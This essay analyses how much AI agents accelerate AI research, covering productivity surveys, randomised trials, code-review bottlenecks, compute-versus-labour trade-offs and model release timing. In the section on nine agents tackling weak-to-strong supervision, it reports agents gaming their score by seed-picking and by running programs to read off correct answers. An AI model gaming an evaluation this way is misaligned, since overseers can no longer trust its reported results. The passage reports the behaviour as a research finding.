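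It is also unclear what the respondents were estimating. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* distinguishes several meanings of "productivity uplift". In the most demanding sense, a 4x uplift means that AI is as useful as having every employee work four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. In a much weaker sense, it means that last week's tasks would have taken four times as long without AI. Redwood Research puts the uplift in the most demanding sense at only about 1.55x, with low confidence, and at about 1.75x for research engineering alone.

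METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and asked about speed and value separately. The median respondent reported a 3-fold gain in speed, but only a 1.4-fold to 2-fold gain in the value of their work, depending on the wording of the question. The gap arises because people take on new tasks when AI makes them quick. Suppose a researcher spends 4 hours of a 40-hour week using AI to build a website that would have taken 120 hours by hand. Without AI, the week's work would have taken 36 + 120 = 156 hours, so the gain in speed is 3.9-fold even if the website has little value.

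Even the answers about value may be too high. METR looked closely at seven people who gave at least two estimates of 10-fold or more. It could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. METR's own employees, who know how often people misjudge this, reported smaller gains than any other group. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, so the respondents were not a random sample.

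Records of the work itself can have the same problem. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used the transcripts of seven technical staff to estimate how much time Claude Code had saved them. The estimates ranged from 1.5-fold to 13-fold on the tasks where they used it, but the author believes their true productivity gain was substantially lower.

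First impressions of a new model can also mislead. In the early weeks of internal use, some Anthropic staff credited Mythos Preview with major research contributions of its own. Anthropic followed up and found that the contributions were real but smaller than they had seemed. In some cases, the model had carefully carried out an approach that a person had specified.

### Trials with and without AI

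Experiments can avoid relying on people's impressions. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 tasks from those projects, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for each. When allowed AI, they mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and the Claude models of the time. Because they had defined the tasks before the coin flip, writing longer code or splitting the work into more pieces could not make AI look better.

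The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer when they could use it. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of nearly 40%. Becker and colleagues warned that the result might not hold for other kinds of work or for later models, and it is weak evidence about the tools of late 2026. It is still important evidence about self-reports, because the developers overstated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. The same error would reduce the 4-fold gain in Anthropic's poll to about 2.7-fold, but nobody knows whether people with far more practice still misjudge their speed by as much.

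METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025, this time with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who returned from the first trial took 18% less time when they could use AI, and the 47 newcomers took 4% less. Both margins of error were wide enough to include no effect. In February 2026 METR said it considered even these estimates unreliable because a growing number of developers refused to take part, not wanting to do half of their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably drove more of them away.

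Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did take part told METR that they withheld tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided any task that would take 20 hours without AI but only two with it. The trial therefore lost many of the people and tasks for which AI helped most, and METR thinks its estimates probably understate the benefit. Some developers also worked on something else while an agent ran, which made it hard to measure how long each task took. This design will become less informative as the tools improve, because fewer people will agree to work without them.

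A newer METR experiment avoids the refusals by giving every participant AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot from November, randomly assigned participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and gave each of them eight hours of active working time to make a script for fine-tuning a model run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This measures the gain from one model to a later one, which is necessary for each round to speed up the next. However, the result comes from a single task with the quick automatic feedback that suits agents.

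## Review, testing and infrastructure between code and a working model

New code must pass several checks before it can run on the training cluster and affect a model. An engineer writes the change on a branch, a separate copy of the codebase where unfinished work can't affect colleagues' work, then opens a pull request, a proposal to add the change to the shared version. Automated tests run the new code on cases with known answers. A colleague reads the code, asks for any corrections and approves it, and the engineer merges it.

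Engineers usually test merged training code on a few chips before running it on thousands, though some faults appear only at scale. They may also hold a change until the next run, because altering code partway through a long run is risky. Automated tests catch crashes much more reliably than subtle errors. If a program mislabels some of the training data or rewards some wrong answers, the run can finish without an error message and still produce a worse model.

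### Amdahl's law and the review queue

Amdahl's law gives the effect of speeding up one part of such a process. If the part takes up a share p of the total time and becomes s times as fast, then:

**overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)**

Suppose coding takes up five days of a ten-day cycle. If coding becomes 8 times as fast, those five days shrink to about 0.6, and the whole cycle takes 5.6 days, making it about 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double the cycle's speed. The gain is smaller if coding takes up less of the cycle. *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved*, a 2026 blog post, cites an estimate by the consultancy Bain that writing and testing code takes 25% to 35% of software development. At 30%, the same 8-fold gain makes the whole cycle less than 1.4 times as fast.

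Kwa's estimate of 2.8 for the same coding share is higher because Kwa assumes 8 times as much code, not 8 times the coding speed, and lets researchers vary how much code they use for each piece of research. Amdahl's law assumes that every cycle needs the same amount of code and of everything else.

It also assumes that the other steps take as long as before, but extra code can slow them down. Suppose a team can review 100 changes a week and 120 arrive. The backlog grows by 20 a week, so after ten weeks it reaches 200 changes and a new one waits two weeks for review.

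Delays build up even before the team reaches its limit, because changes arrive unevenly and some take longer to read than others. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, the average time from submission to finished review, in weeks, is 1 divided by the gap between weekly capacity and weekly arrivals. For a team with a capacity of 100 and a 40-hour week, this gives:

| Changes arriving per week | Average time to a finished review |
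|---|---|
| 80 | 2 working hours |
| 90 | 4 working hours |
| 95 | 8 working hours |
| 99 | 40 working hours |
| 100 or more | Keeps growing |

Increasing the number of changes by less than a quarter can therefore make the wait 20 times as long. A company in this position can find more reviewers, review each change less carefully, let some changes skip human review, or make its engineers wait.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

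*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company that eventually did all four. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within 12 months, and the company paid for AI tools without a spending limit. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The monthly number of pull requests per active developer rose by a factor of 2.09, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

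AI may not have caused all of this increase. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI increased output about 1.5-fold. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at once in early 2026. Some of that could also have come from AI, such as automated reviewers, so the total effect could be anywhere from 1.5-fold to 2.09-fold. The exact size is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

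The whole company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The load on each reviewer doubled, and the nature of the reviews changed.

| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A comment written by a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. Careful reviews also became slower. Among pull requests that received written human comments, the slowest tenth took more than about 63 hours from first commit to merge before the surge. This cutoff rose to a peak near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. Delays across the whole company fell again only because more changes bypassed review with written human comments.

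The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes, known as reverts, did not rise. This is good evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but the revert rate does not count bugs that nobody has noticed, bugs that engineers fix with a new patch, or code that will be hard to maintain. He and colleagues therefore do not rule out a hidden decline in quality.

They also found that after each of three new Claude models came out, developers who used AI did not gain significantly more than those who did not. If new models added nothing, the feedback loop would stop at this step and gains would not compound. But by the last release only 36 developers were still working without AI, so the comparison is imprecise. It would also miss any benefit that reached everyone at once.

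### From commits to releases

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), a much larger study of more than 100,000 GitHub developers, found signs that newer models help more. Among the earliest users of Claude Code, the tool's effect on output rose sharply once Claude Opus 4.5 became available in November 2025. There was no such rise among users of an autocomplete tool whose model stayed the same, which suggests that the better model mattered more than practice.

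The researchers combined GitHub's public records with Microsoft's internal data on its Copilot tools to find out when each developer started using AI. They matched each of these developers with one who had been similarly active exactly a year earlier, because people working at the same time might have been using AI without leaving a trace. They compared each pair over the following 30 weeks. The study covers autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

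Together, the three kinds of tool raised the number of commits (small, recorded sets of code changes) by 180%, but releases (finished versions for others to use) rose by only 30%.

| Stage | Output with all three kinds of tool, compared with none |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3× |
| Files changed | 3.9× |
| Commits | 2.8× |
| Pull requests | 2.5× |
| Projects worked on | 1.5× |
| Releases | 1.3× |

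People might adopt a tool just as they begin a busy period, which would make the tool look more useful than it is. To test for this, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to Docker, a programming tool without AI. Docker's adopters made 23% more commits in the long run, compared with 109% more for people who adopted AI agents that work alongside them. Busy periods therefore can't explain most of the effect.

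The researchers attribute the shrinking gains to the human work needed at each stage. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between one stage's output and human effort at the next, so extra code is a poor substitute for people's time. By their estimates, unlimited output at one stage would raise output at the next by at most about 59%. They call the model highly stylised, and they fitted it only to the results for autocomplete, which helps only with the first stage. Agents did better than the model predicted because they also help with later stages. As AI takes over more of those stages, more of the gain could reach finished software.

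Kwa argued that Anthropic's researchers probably wouldn't write 8 times as much code if other work were a strict bottleneck. The GitHub results weaken this argument, since developers there wrote 17 times as many lines but published 1.3 times as many releases. However, the number of releases doesn't measure how much each one contains. A project that publishes monthly may put twice as much into each release without changing its schedule, so the 30% increase in releases could understate the gain.

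### Whether these results apply to AI companies

Demirer and colleagues studied public projects and note that their data leave out internal software, which companies use to train models. Internal code doesn't need a polished release. A researcher can use a colleague's new tool the day it is merged, or earlier, so the release stage, the last and weakest in the GitHub data, only partly applies.

The company that He et al. studied is a closer match to leading AI companies because it has a generous budget and strongly pushes its staff to use AI. AI adoption brought a 44% gain in code repositories created since 2022, but only 12% in older ones, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Those leading companies may gain more, since much of their code is recent and their staff use new models before the public can. He et al. also found that the heaviest users produced about three times as many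 pull requests as before, although this may be because productive people use AI more.

Review is a constraint at AI companies too. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) called it a bottleneck in March, when code output per engineer had tripled in a year. Output rose much further in the following months. Before the company introduced its new automated reviewer, only 16% of its pull requests received substantive comments. Anthropic was therefore merging most of its code without detailed feedback, rather than holding every change for a careful reading.

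*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looks at public AI repositories from 224 organisations, including 179 prominent AI developers. People other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI, the same share as in early 2024. The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappears after adjusting for how much each contributor produces. The rate was lowest for people who run fleets of agents, falling below 30%. This group's rate was only about 50% before agents came into use, so AI explains just part of the difference. Public repositories may be a poor guide to how companies review the code for their most expensive training runs.

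### Automated review as a way past the bottleneck

AI can also do some of the reviewing. In Anthropic's system, several agents search a pull request for bugs in parallel, check the findings to remove false alarms and rank the rest by severity. A review takes about 20 minutes on average and usually costs $15 to $25. At that price, reviewing the 44 pull requests that each developer in He and colleagues' study produced in April 2026 would cost roughly $660 to $1,100, close to the $856 per developer that the company spent on Claude Code that month.

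With this system, the share of Anthropic's pull requests that receive substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect, though they may not bother to mark every false alarm. In one case, the system flagged a routine-looking one-line change that would have stopped a service from verifying its users, and the engineer said afterwards they would not have caught it.

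Anthropic also tested automated review on its past code changes. If the reviewer had read every change, it would have stopped about a third of the bugs that later caused incidents on claude.ai, the company's chat website. Existing checks had missed all of these bugs, so catching a third would be a real improvement. But if the number of serious bugs had grown in proportion to the eightfold rise in code, removing a third would still leave more than five times as many as before.

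The test also can't show whether AI could replace human reviewers, because it leaves out bugs that people caught and an AI might have missed. It covers only failures that someone noticed, so it may miss an error in training code that makes a model slightly worse.

Automated review shortens the human queue only if it saves people more time than it takes. A list of likely bugs can help a reviewer finish sooner, but someone still has to judge whether the bugs are real. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey in which 89% of developers said they check whether AI comments on a pull request are valid. The survey does not support the idea that AI review removes the difficulties caused by a growing number of changes, but it cannot rule out a benefit either, because overloaded teams may be the most likely to try AI review.

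Anthropic's system leaves final approval to people, and Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop* advises customers to require a person's approval as well, so human attention still limits speed. The company in He and colleagues' study began letting AI approve some changes without a person. Those changes no longer wait for a reviewer, but the quality of the merged code then depends on how much the automated checks catch.

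### Infrastructure work and the next training run

Infrastructure work can feed back into model development quite directly, because it affects how much useful training a company gets from its chips. In a test that Anthropic has repeated for successive models, Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make that code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

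In June 2026 Anthropic discovered a bug that had affected all the earlier runs. The test had not specified a processor type, so results depended partly on the hardware each attempt happened to get. The company repeated the test on a single fixed setup, with about 30 attempts per model.

| Model | Average speed-up in the corrected test |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 4.0× |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16.5× |
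| Claude Mythos Preview | 60.8× |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 32.6× |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 69.6× |

The corrected results still show rapid progress, with a roughly 15-fold improvement from Opus 4 to Mythos Preview. Opus 4.8 scored lower than the model before it mainly because it tended to stop after one round of further improvements, so the test measures persistence as well as skill. Anthropic did not run the test for Claude Mythos 5.1 in September because recent models had already passed the highest human scores on many similar tasks.

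Anthropic warns against reading these numbers as real-world training speed-ups, because they depend on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. Engineers have usually already tuned the code for a full-scale run, where small savings are worth a great deal of money. Amdahl's law also limits the overall gain. If AI makes a calculation that takes up 10% of a run 50 times as fast, the whole run becomes only about 1.11 times as fast. That gain is still valuable, because every later run that uses the same code benefits too.

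Fixing a fault faster saves a larger share of the time on a short run than on a long one. Claude found the cause of the crashing training jobs in two hours, which Anthropic compared with two to three days of human work, but we can't tell from this how long the chips would have stood idle. If the crashes had stopped a 90-day training run for two and a half days, preventing the delay would have saved less than 3% of the run. The same delay would more than triple the time to get a result from a one-day experiment. The failure affected tens of thousands of jobs, so most of them were probably experiments or other small runs.

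A repair like this restores the normal pace but does not make the next run faster. Quicker repairs can raise the average pace if faults are common, but there is a limit. If a cluster loses 10% of its time to faults, eliminating them all would increase its useful time by 11%.

The 800 fixes that Claude made in April 2026 are less directly related to training. They reduced errors in Anthropic's API, the service through which other software sends requests to Claude, so they probably helped customers most. Researchers may also have benefited if their experiments rely on the same service. The engineer thought the fixes replaced four years of human work, but that saving would not necessarily reduce the work needed to develop the next model.

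Anthropic keeps many of its internal measures secret for competitive reasons, so outsiders cannot calculate how much these improvements contribute to a full-scale run. In June 2026 the company judged that AI helped substantially with specific, well-defined tasks, especially in engineering, but fell well short of producing a sustained doubling of its overall pace of AI progress. It had still not seen such a doubling in September.

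## Experiments, computing power and research judgement

Once the code works, a research group still has to test whether the idea behind it is good. Each step from idea to result can limit how quickly the group completes experiments, and AI shortens some steps much more than others.

| Step | What AI changes | What still limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Having ideas | Agents propose more than a group can test | Judging which ideas deserve a test |
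| Implementation | Agents write and debug most of the code | Subtle errors and review |
| Waiting for chips | Little, apart from fewer wasted runs | The number of chips |
| Running the experiment | Faster code shortens some runs | The amount of calculation |
| Interpretation | Agents analyse and summarise results | Deciding whether a result is real and will hold for larger models |

Anthropic says running an experiment now takes almost no human time but still requires compute. Its staff have far more new ideas, tools and simulations than the company can pursue.

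### Ten times as many proposals on the same chips

Suppose a group has 1,000 chips and a typical experiment uses 100 of them for two days. The group can run ten experiments at once, or 35 a week. If agents raise the number of proposed experiments from 35 a week to 350, the group can still run only 35 of them.

The extra proposals help only if the group can tell which ones are good. If one in ten would improve the model, a group that chooses at random will find 3.5 improvements a week on average, however many proposals it has. A group that could recognise every good idea in advance would find 35. Real groups fall in between, depending on what researchers call "taste", an intuitive sense of which ideas will work.

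The group could also give each experiment a tenth of the compute and run all 350, but small experiments can be misleading. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example about mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each input. In the example, the design makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10^20 operations and 4 times as efficient in one of 10^25. A group that tested only small models could discard it. Davidson thinks this effect probably doesn't slow AI-driven progress significantly, given how companies are likely to measure their algorithms.

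More tests also produce more false successes. If a useless change has a 5% chance of looking helpful, 35 tests of useless changes produce about two false successes and 350 produce about 18. The group then needs more chips to repeat the promising experiments and identify the false successes.

OpenAI's researchers seem to have had more work ready than chips to run it on. After the company confined its Astra model to high-security environments in August 2026, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in a week. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which OpenAI says made up for about 85% of the drop. These figures imply that total use in the workloads it analysed fell by only about 2%, though the replacement experiments may have been less valuable.

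### Agents in OpenAI's research organisation

OpenAI uses Epoch AI's catalogue of research tasks to sort its agents' work into six phases:

1. Deciding what to work on and where to put resources
2. Designing research ideas and engineering specifications
3. Building code and datasets
4. Running training, evaluations and hardware
5. Analysing experiments and models
6. Communicating findings and decisions

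OpenAI measures agents' output in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model produces. That output grew in every category between January and August 2026, though high-level planning remained a tiny part of it. People still set priorities and judge which results to pursue, but token counts are a poor measure of who makes the decisions. Dropping a project can take one sentence, while building it takes thousands of lines of code, so planning would use few tokens even if agents did all of it.

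In mid-August, OpenAI used 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday, or 24.8 agent-hours per eight-hour day, which a researcher could reach by keeping about three agents running throughout. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher by use was consuming more than $600 worth of agent computation a day, and the researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000.

Use rose fastest when the tools were changing. In an earlier report, OpenAI found that median use in its research department was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, describes a chart in which the median researcher's daily spending climbs from about $150 in June to $600 in late August. He guesses that the steep rise began when staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, a better model changed researchers' work within weeks,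 as the compounding argument requires. However, spending could rise simply because a new model costs more to run.

OpenAI says its agents have reached the level of a "research intern" and can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It expects its researchers to spend more of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate, which it thinks will become the main bottlenecks.

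### Nine agents on an open research problem

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, published in April 2026, describes an experiment in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 had control of nearly the whole research cycle. They worked on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. This problem stands in for a future in which people must supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

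A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had trained on correct answers. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents then proposed their own ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings on a forum. After five more days and a total of 800 agent-hours, they reached 0.97. The work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

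The comparison does not show that agents are four times as good as researchers. If the two people worked eight-hour days, they spent about 112 hours on the problem, a seventh of the agents' total. They also tuned known methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. Anthropic deliberately chose a problem that suits automation. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that each fine-tuning run took less than two hours and that a server returned a score automatically. The experiment therefore avoided much of the waiting and interpretation that slow down research on large models.

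Not all of the agents' methods worked on other tasks. The agents had developed them on a dataset about which chat responses people prefer, and Anthropic then tried the two best methods on mathematics and coding.

| Method | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| Best on chat data | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Second best on chat data | 0.75 | Made results worse |

Anthropic also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using the systems that train its products. The gain was 0.5 points, too small to distinguish from noise. Anthropic's summary describes this as the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues report that it had scored 0.78, so the method that scored 0.97 may not have been tested at that scale. They suspect the gain was small because of how they elicited preferences from the larger model. Even so, the trial shows that a method with a large gain on small models can have a much smaller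 one in production, and finding this out requires further experiments on large models.

Later work had more success with transfer. In a follow-up that Anthropic published in August 2026, Claude trained models to do better on public benchmarks of alignment failures, such as deception and sycophancy. Its best method for reducing deception also worked on a model 4.5 times as large, though the gap between a small open model and a leading commercial one is much larger than that.

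The April experiment also shows how parallel agents can waste effort. Anthropic had given each agent a different, loosely worded starting direction. Without these, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still scored almost three times as high as the human researchers. Nine copies of one model therefore achieve less than nine equally capable researchers with different ideas would. In the Jones equation, this duplication would lower λ, the exponent on research labour.

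Some agents improved their scores without solving the problem. One method was to train models with many random seeds, the numbers that determine the chance elements of a run, and use the luckiest model to train the next. On the coding task, an agent realized it could run the programs and read off the right answers. The researchers detected and disqualified such entries but had not predicted any of these tricks. Anthropic concludes that the main bottleneck in alignment research could shift from generating ideas to evaluating them.

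Anthropic also suggests that trying many ideas might make up for a lack of research taste, since agents that can run many experiments that each need little computing power may find by trial and error what an expert would have guessed. This is plausible when a trial takes two hours on a small model, but much less so when each trial occupies thousands of chips for a week.

### Choosing the next step

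Anthropic has tested research judgement more directly. It used real sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It found 129 moments when the researcher chose a direction that sent the session off course. For each one, it showed various Claude models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had suggested the better step.

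Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. With 129 cases, each percentage has a margin of error of about 8 points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain.

Anthropic picked moments when the researcher's choice was known to have gone badly, so neither figure means that the model has better judgement than a researcher. In another 127 moments, when the researcher's next move was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If that figure applies to Mythos Preview, more than two-thirds of a researcher's decisions would have to be weak for the model to win half of all comparisons. Most decisions probably fall between the two groups, so how the model compares with researchers overall is unknown.

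The result matters for throughput because each good choice saves experiments. If a group usually follows two dead ends before it finds the cause of a problem, avoiding one cuts its investigations from three to two. The same chips can then support 1.5 times as many findings. But the test covers only steps within a project that a person has already chosen. Anthropic says that large gaps remain in Claude's ability to choose goals.

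### Whether labour can replace experiment compute

Better judgement is one way for labour to replace compute. A larger or more capable research staff could design experiments more carefully, stop failing runs early and learn more from small models. But ideas eventually need testing at a realistic scale, which may require a fixed amount of compute however capable the staff are. How far labour can replace compute depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labour and experiment compute, which is above 1 if they are substitutes and below 1 if they are complements.

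In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate this elasticity, which is the percentage by which the ratio of compute to staff rises when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute. They used 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, each for one company in one year. Over this period, the price of a calculation fell sharply relative to wages. If companies can easily replace labour with compute, they should have responded by using much more compute per employee.

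The first model estimates the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute at 2.58, which makes them strong substitutes. The second model measures research compute by the number of near-frontier experiments it can support, meaning experiments close in size to the largest models. These experiments became more expensive even as each calculation became cheaper, because the models grew so much. The second estimate is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the true value is zero, labour and compute are perfect complements, and additional researchers would achieve nothing without additional near-frontier experiments.

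The two estimates disagree because they rest on different assumptions about how much computing power a useful experiment needs. Cheaper chips let researchers run more experiments each year if they can learn what they need from experiments of a fixed size, but may not increase the number at all if useful experiments must grow with the largest models.

The data cannot show which assumption is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute. A different but constant ratio would not affect their estimates, but a ratio that changed over time could. The assumption also makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same every year, and Whitfill and Wu warn that it could make their second estimate badly wrong. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs accounted for only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute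 spending in 2024, which suggests a very different ratio, at least for that company and year.

Epoch AI, quoted in the essay *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, has pointed out that complements are common in the rest of the economy, citing an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 between labour and capital in US manufacturing. Factories may be a poor guide to AI research, but no good direct estimate exists. A forecasting model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) goes further. Partly to keep the mathematics simple, it treats experiment compute as the only research input, so faster researchers make no difference in the model.

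In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland ask readers to imagine a company with the same total compute as a leading laboratory but far fewer researchers and much less time. They argue that anyone who expects this company to make much less progress should also expect a company with many fast automated researchers to make much more.

This argument shows that labour matters, but adding labour may speed research up much less than cutting it slows research down. If the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is 0.7, and labour has slightly more weight than compute, cutting labour to a tenth would reduce the pace of research to about 22% of its former level. Multiplying labour by ten would raise the pace only about 2.7-fold.

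Forethought suggests that better algorithms could ease the compute limit, since they have historically made experiments more efficient, allowing the same chips to run more of them over time. In Whitfill and Wu's second model, better algorithms don't ease the limit, because they also make the frontier model more capable, and an experiment of near-frontier size still uses the same fraction of the compute. Forethought's argument is stronger if researchers can learn from models that lag behind the frontier.

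### From researcher uplift to overall R&D speed-up

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research offers a simple compromise between these views:

**R&D speed-up = (labour speed-up)^0.55 × (increase in experiment compute)^0.45**

The exponents add up to 1, so doubling both inputs doubles the pace. Kwa used this Cobb-Douglas form, which has an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1, for code and other work. The exponents are judgements rather than measurements, and Greenblatt trusts the form only for increases of less than about 30-fold.

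The next table compares this rule with the other elasticities, using a standard formula and the same weights of 0.55 and 0.45. Each entry shows how many times as fast research becomes when compute stays fixed.

| Elasticity of substitution | Labour 2× | Labour 10× | Labour 100× | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (perfect complements) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.7 (US manufacturing) | 1.4 | 2.7 | 4.5 | 6.4 |
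| 1 (Greenblatt's rule) | 1.5 | 3.5 | 13 | None |
| 2.58 (Whitfill and Wu's first estimate) | 1.5 | 5.1 | 41 | None |

Apart from perfect complements, the assumptions give almost the same answer when labour doubles but very different answers when it grows 100-fold. Measurements at today's level of uplift are therefore weak evidence about whether compute will become a severe bottleneck once AI does most of the research.

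At today's level, the exponent on labour matters more. Greenblatt considers values from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. The 2.5-fold uplift in this table is Kwa's central estimate for Anthropic.

| Exponent on labour | R&D speed-up from a 2.5-fold uplift | Uplift needed for a 2-fold R&D speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3× | 10× |
| 0.55 | 1.7× | 3.5× |
| 0.7 | 1.9× | 2.7× |

"Labour speed-up" here means everyone working faster at everything. Running more agents in parallel helps less, partly because some tasks must follow one another, so OpenAI's 3.1 agent-workdays can't go into the formula as a 3.1-fold or 4.1-fold increase in labour.

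The rule covers improvements that come from research, but models also improve because companies train them with more compute. Greenblatt attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to algorithms and one-third to larger training runs. AI help with research speeds up only the algorithmic part. To double total progress, research must become 2.5 times as fast, since 2/3 × 2.5 + 1/3 = 2. This requires a labour speed-up of about 5.3-fold. The 3.5-fold speed-up that Kwa uses would double only the pace of research.

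Together, these losses are large. In April 2026 *My picture of the present in AI* estimated a 1.6-fold speed-up in engineering at the leading company but only about a 1.15-fold speed-up in overall AI progress. Even if every part of a researcher's job had become 1.6 times as fast, Greenblatt's figures would imply only a 1.2-fold speed-up in overall progress.

Anthropic's estimate implies that faster labour speeds up progress much less than Greenblatt's rule does. When Anthropic reported a 4-fold productivity gain from Mythos Preview, it said that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times as much uplift. Under Greenblatt's rule, a true 40-fold labour speed-up would make total progress more than five times as fast. The exponent on labour would have to be about 0.19 for that speed-up to only double progress. Either Anthropic considers compute a much tighter constraint than Greenblatt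 does, or the 4-fold figure from its staff survey means something weaker than everyone working four times as fast. Anthropic has not published the model behind its estimate.

Growth in compute can make research faster even when AI help stays the same. Kwa says compute is tripling every year, which under the rule makes research about 3^0.45 = 1.6 times as fast each year. If compute grew 8-fold while researcher uplift rose to 3.5, research would be about 5.1 times as fast. Only a 2-fold speed-up would count as due to AI, because the usual definition holds compute constant.

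The two kinds of growth are also hard to separate. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that when AI makes researchers faster, a company has a strong incentive to buy them more experiment compute. METR attributed 80% of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's R&D to AI. Tadepalli estimates that this share falls below half once the likely growth in research compute is counted separately. But if the company bought the chips because AI made its researchers faster, some of the acceleration from those chips should also be attributed to AI.

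In December 2026 Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, and outsiders have typically overestimated their training compute. This suggests that algorithms may account for more than two-thirds of progress at Anthropic. If their share were 80%, doubling total progress would take a labour speed-up of about 4.4 instead of 5.3.

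Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are compatible, because a company can train its final models with little compute after using a great deal of it to discover the algorithms that make this possible. The importance of algorithms therefore does not show that faster researchers could have found them without more chips.

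## What determines the time between model releases

Outsiders usually learn what a research group has achieved when its company releases a model. The time between releases depends partly on how fast the group works, but also on how many models the company develops at once, how much improvement it saves up for each one, how many chips it has, and how long it tests a finished model before release.

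### What counts as a release

One workable definition of a release is the first day the general public can use or download a model with new weights. Many launches are hard to classify even under this simple definition.

Anthropic sometimes gives one model two names. On June 9, 2026, it launched Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic describes them as the same underlying model with different safeguards. The weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers certain cybersecurity, biology and chemistry requests made to Fable 5, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which followed in November, are also one model under two names. Each pair is a single release under the definition above, though counting by name would give two releases zero days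 apart.

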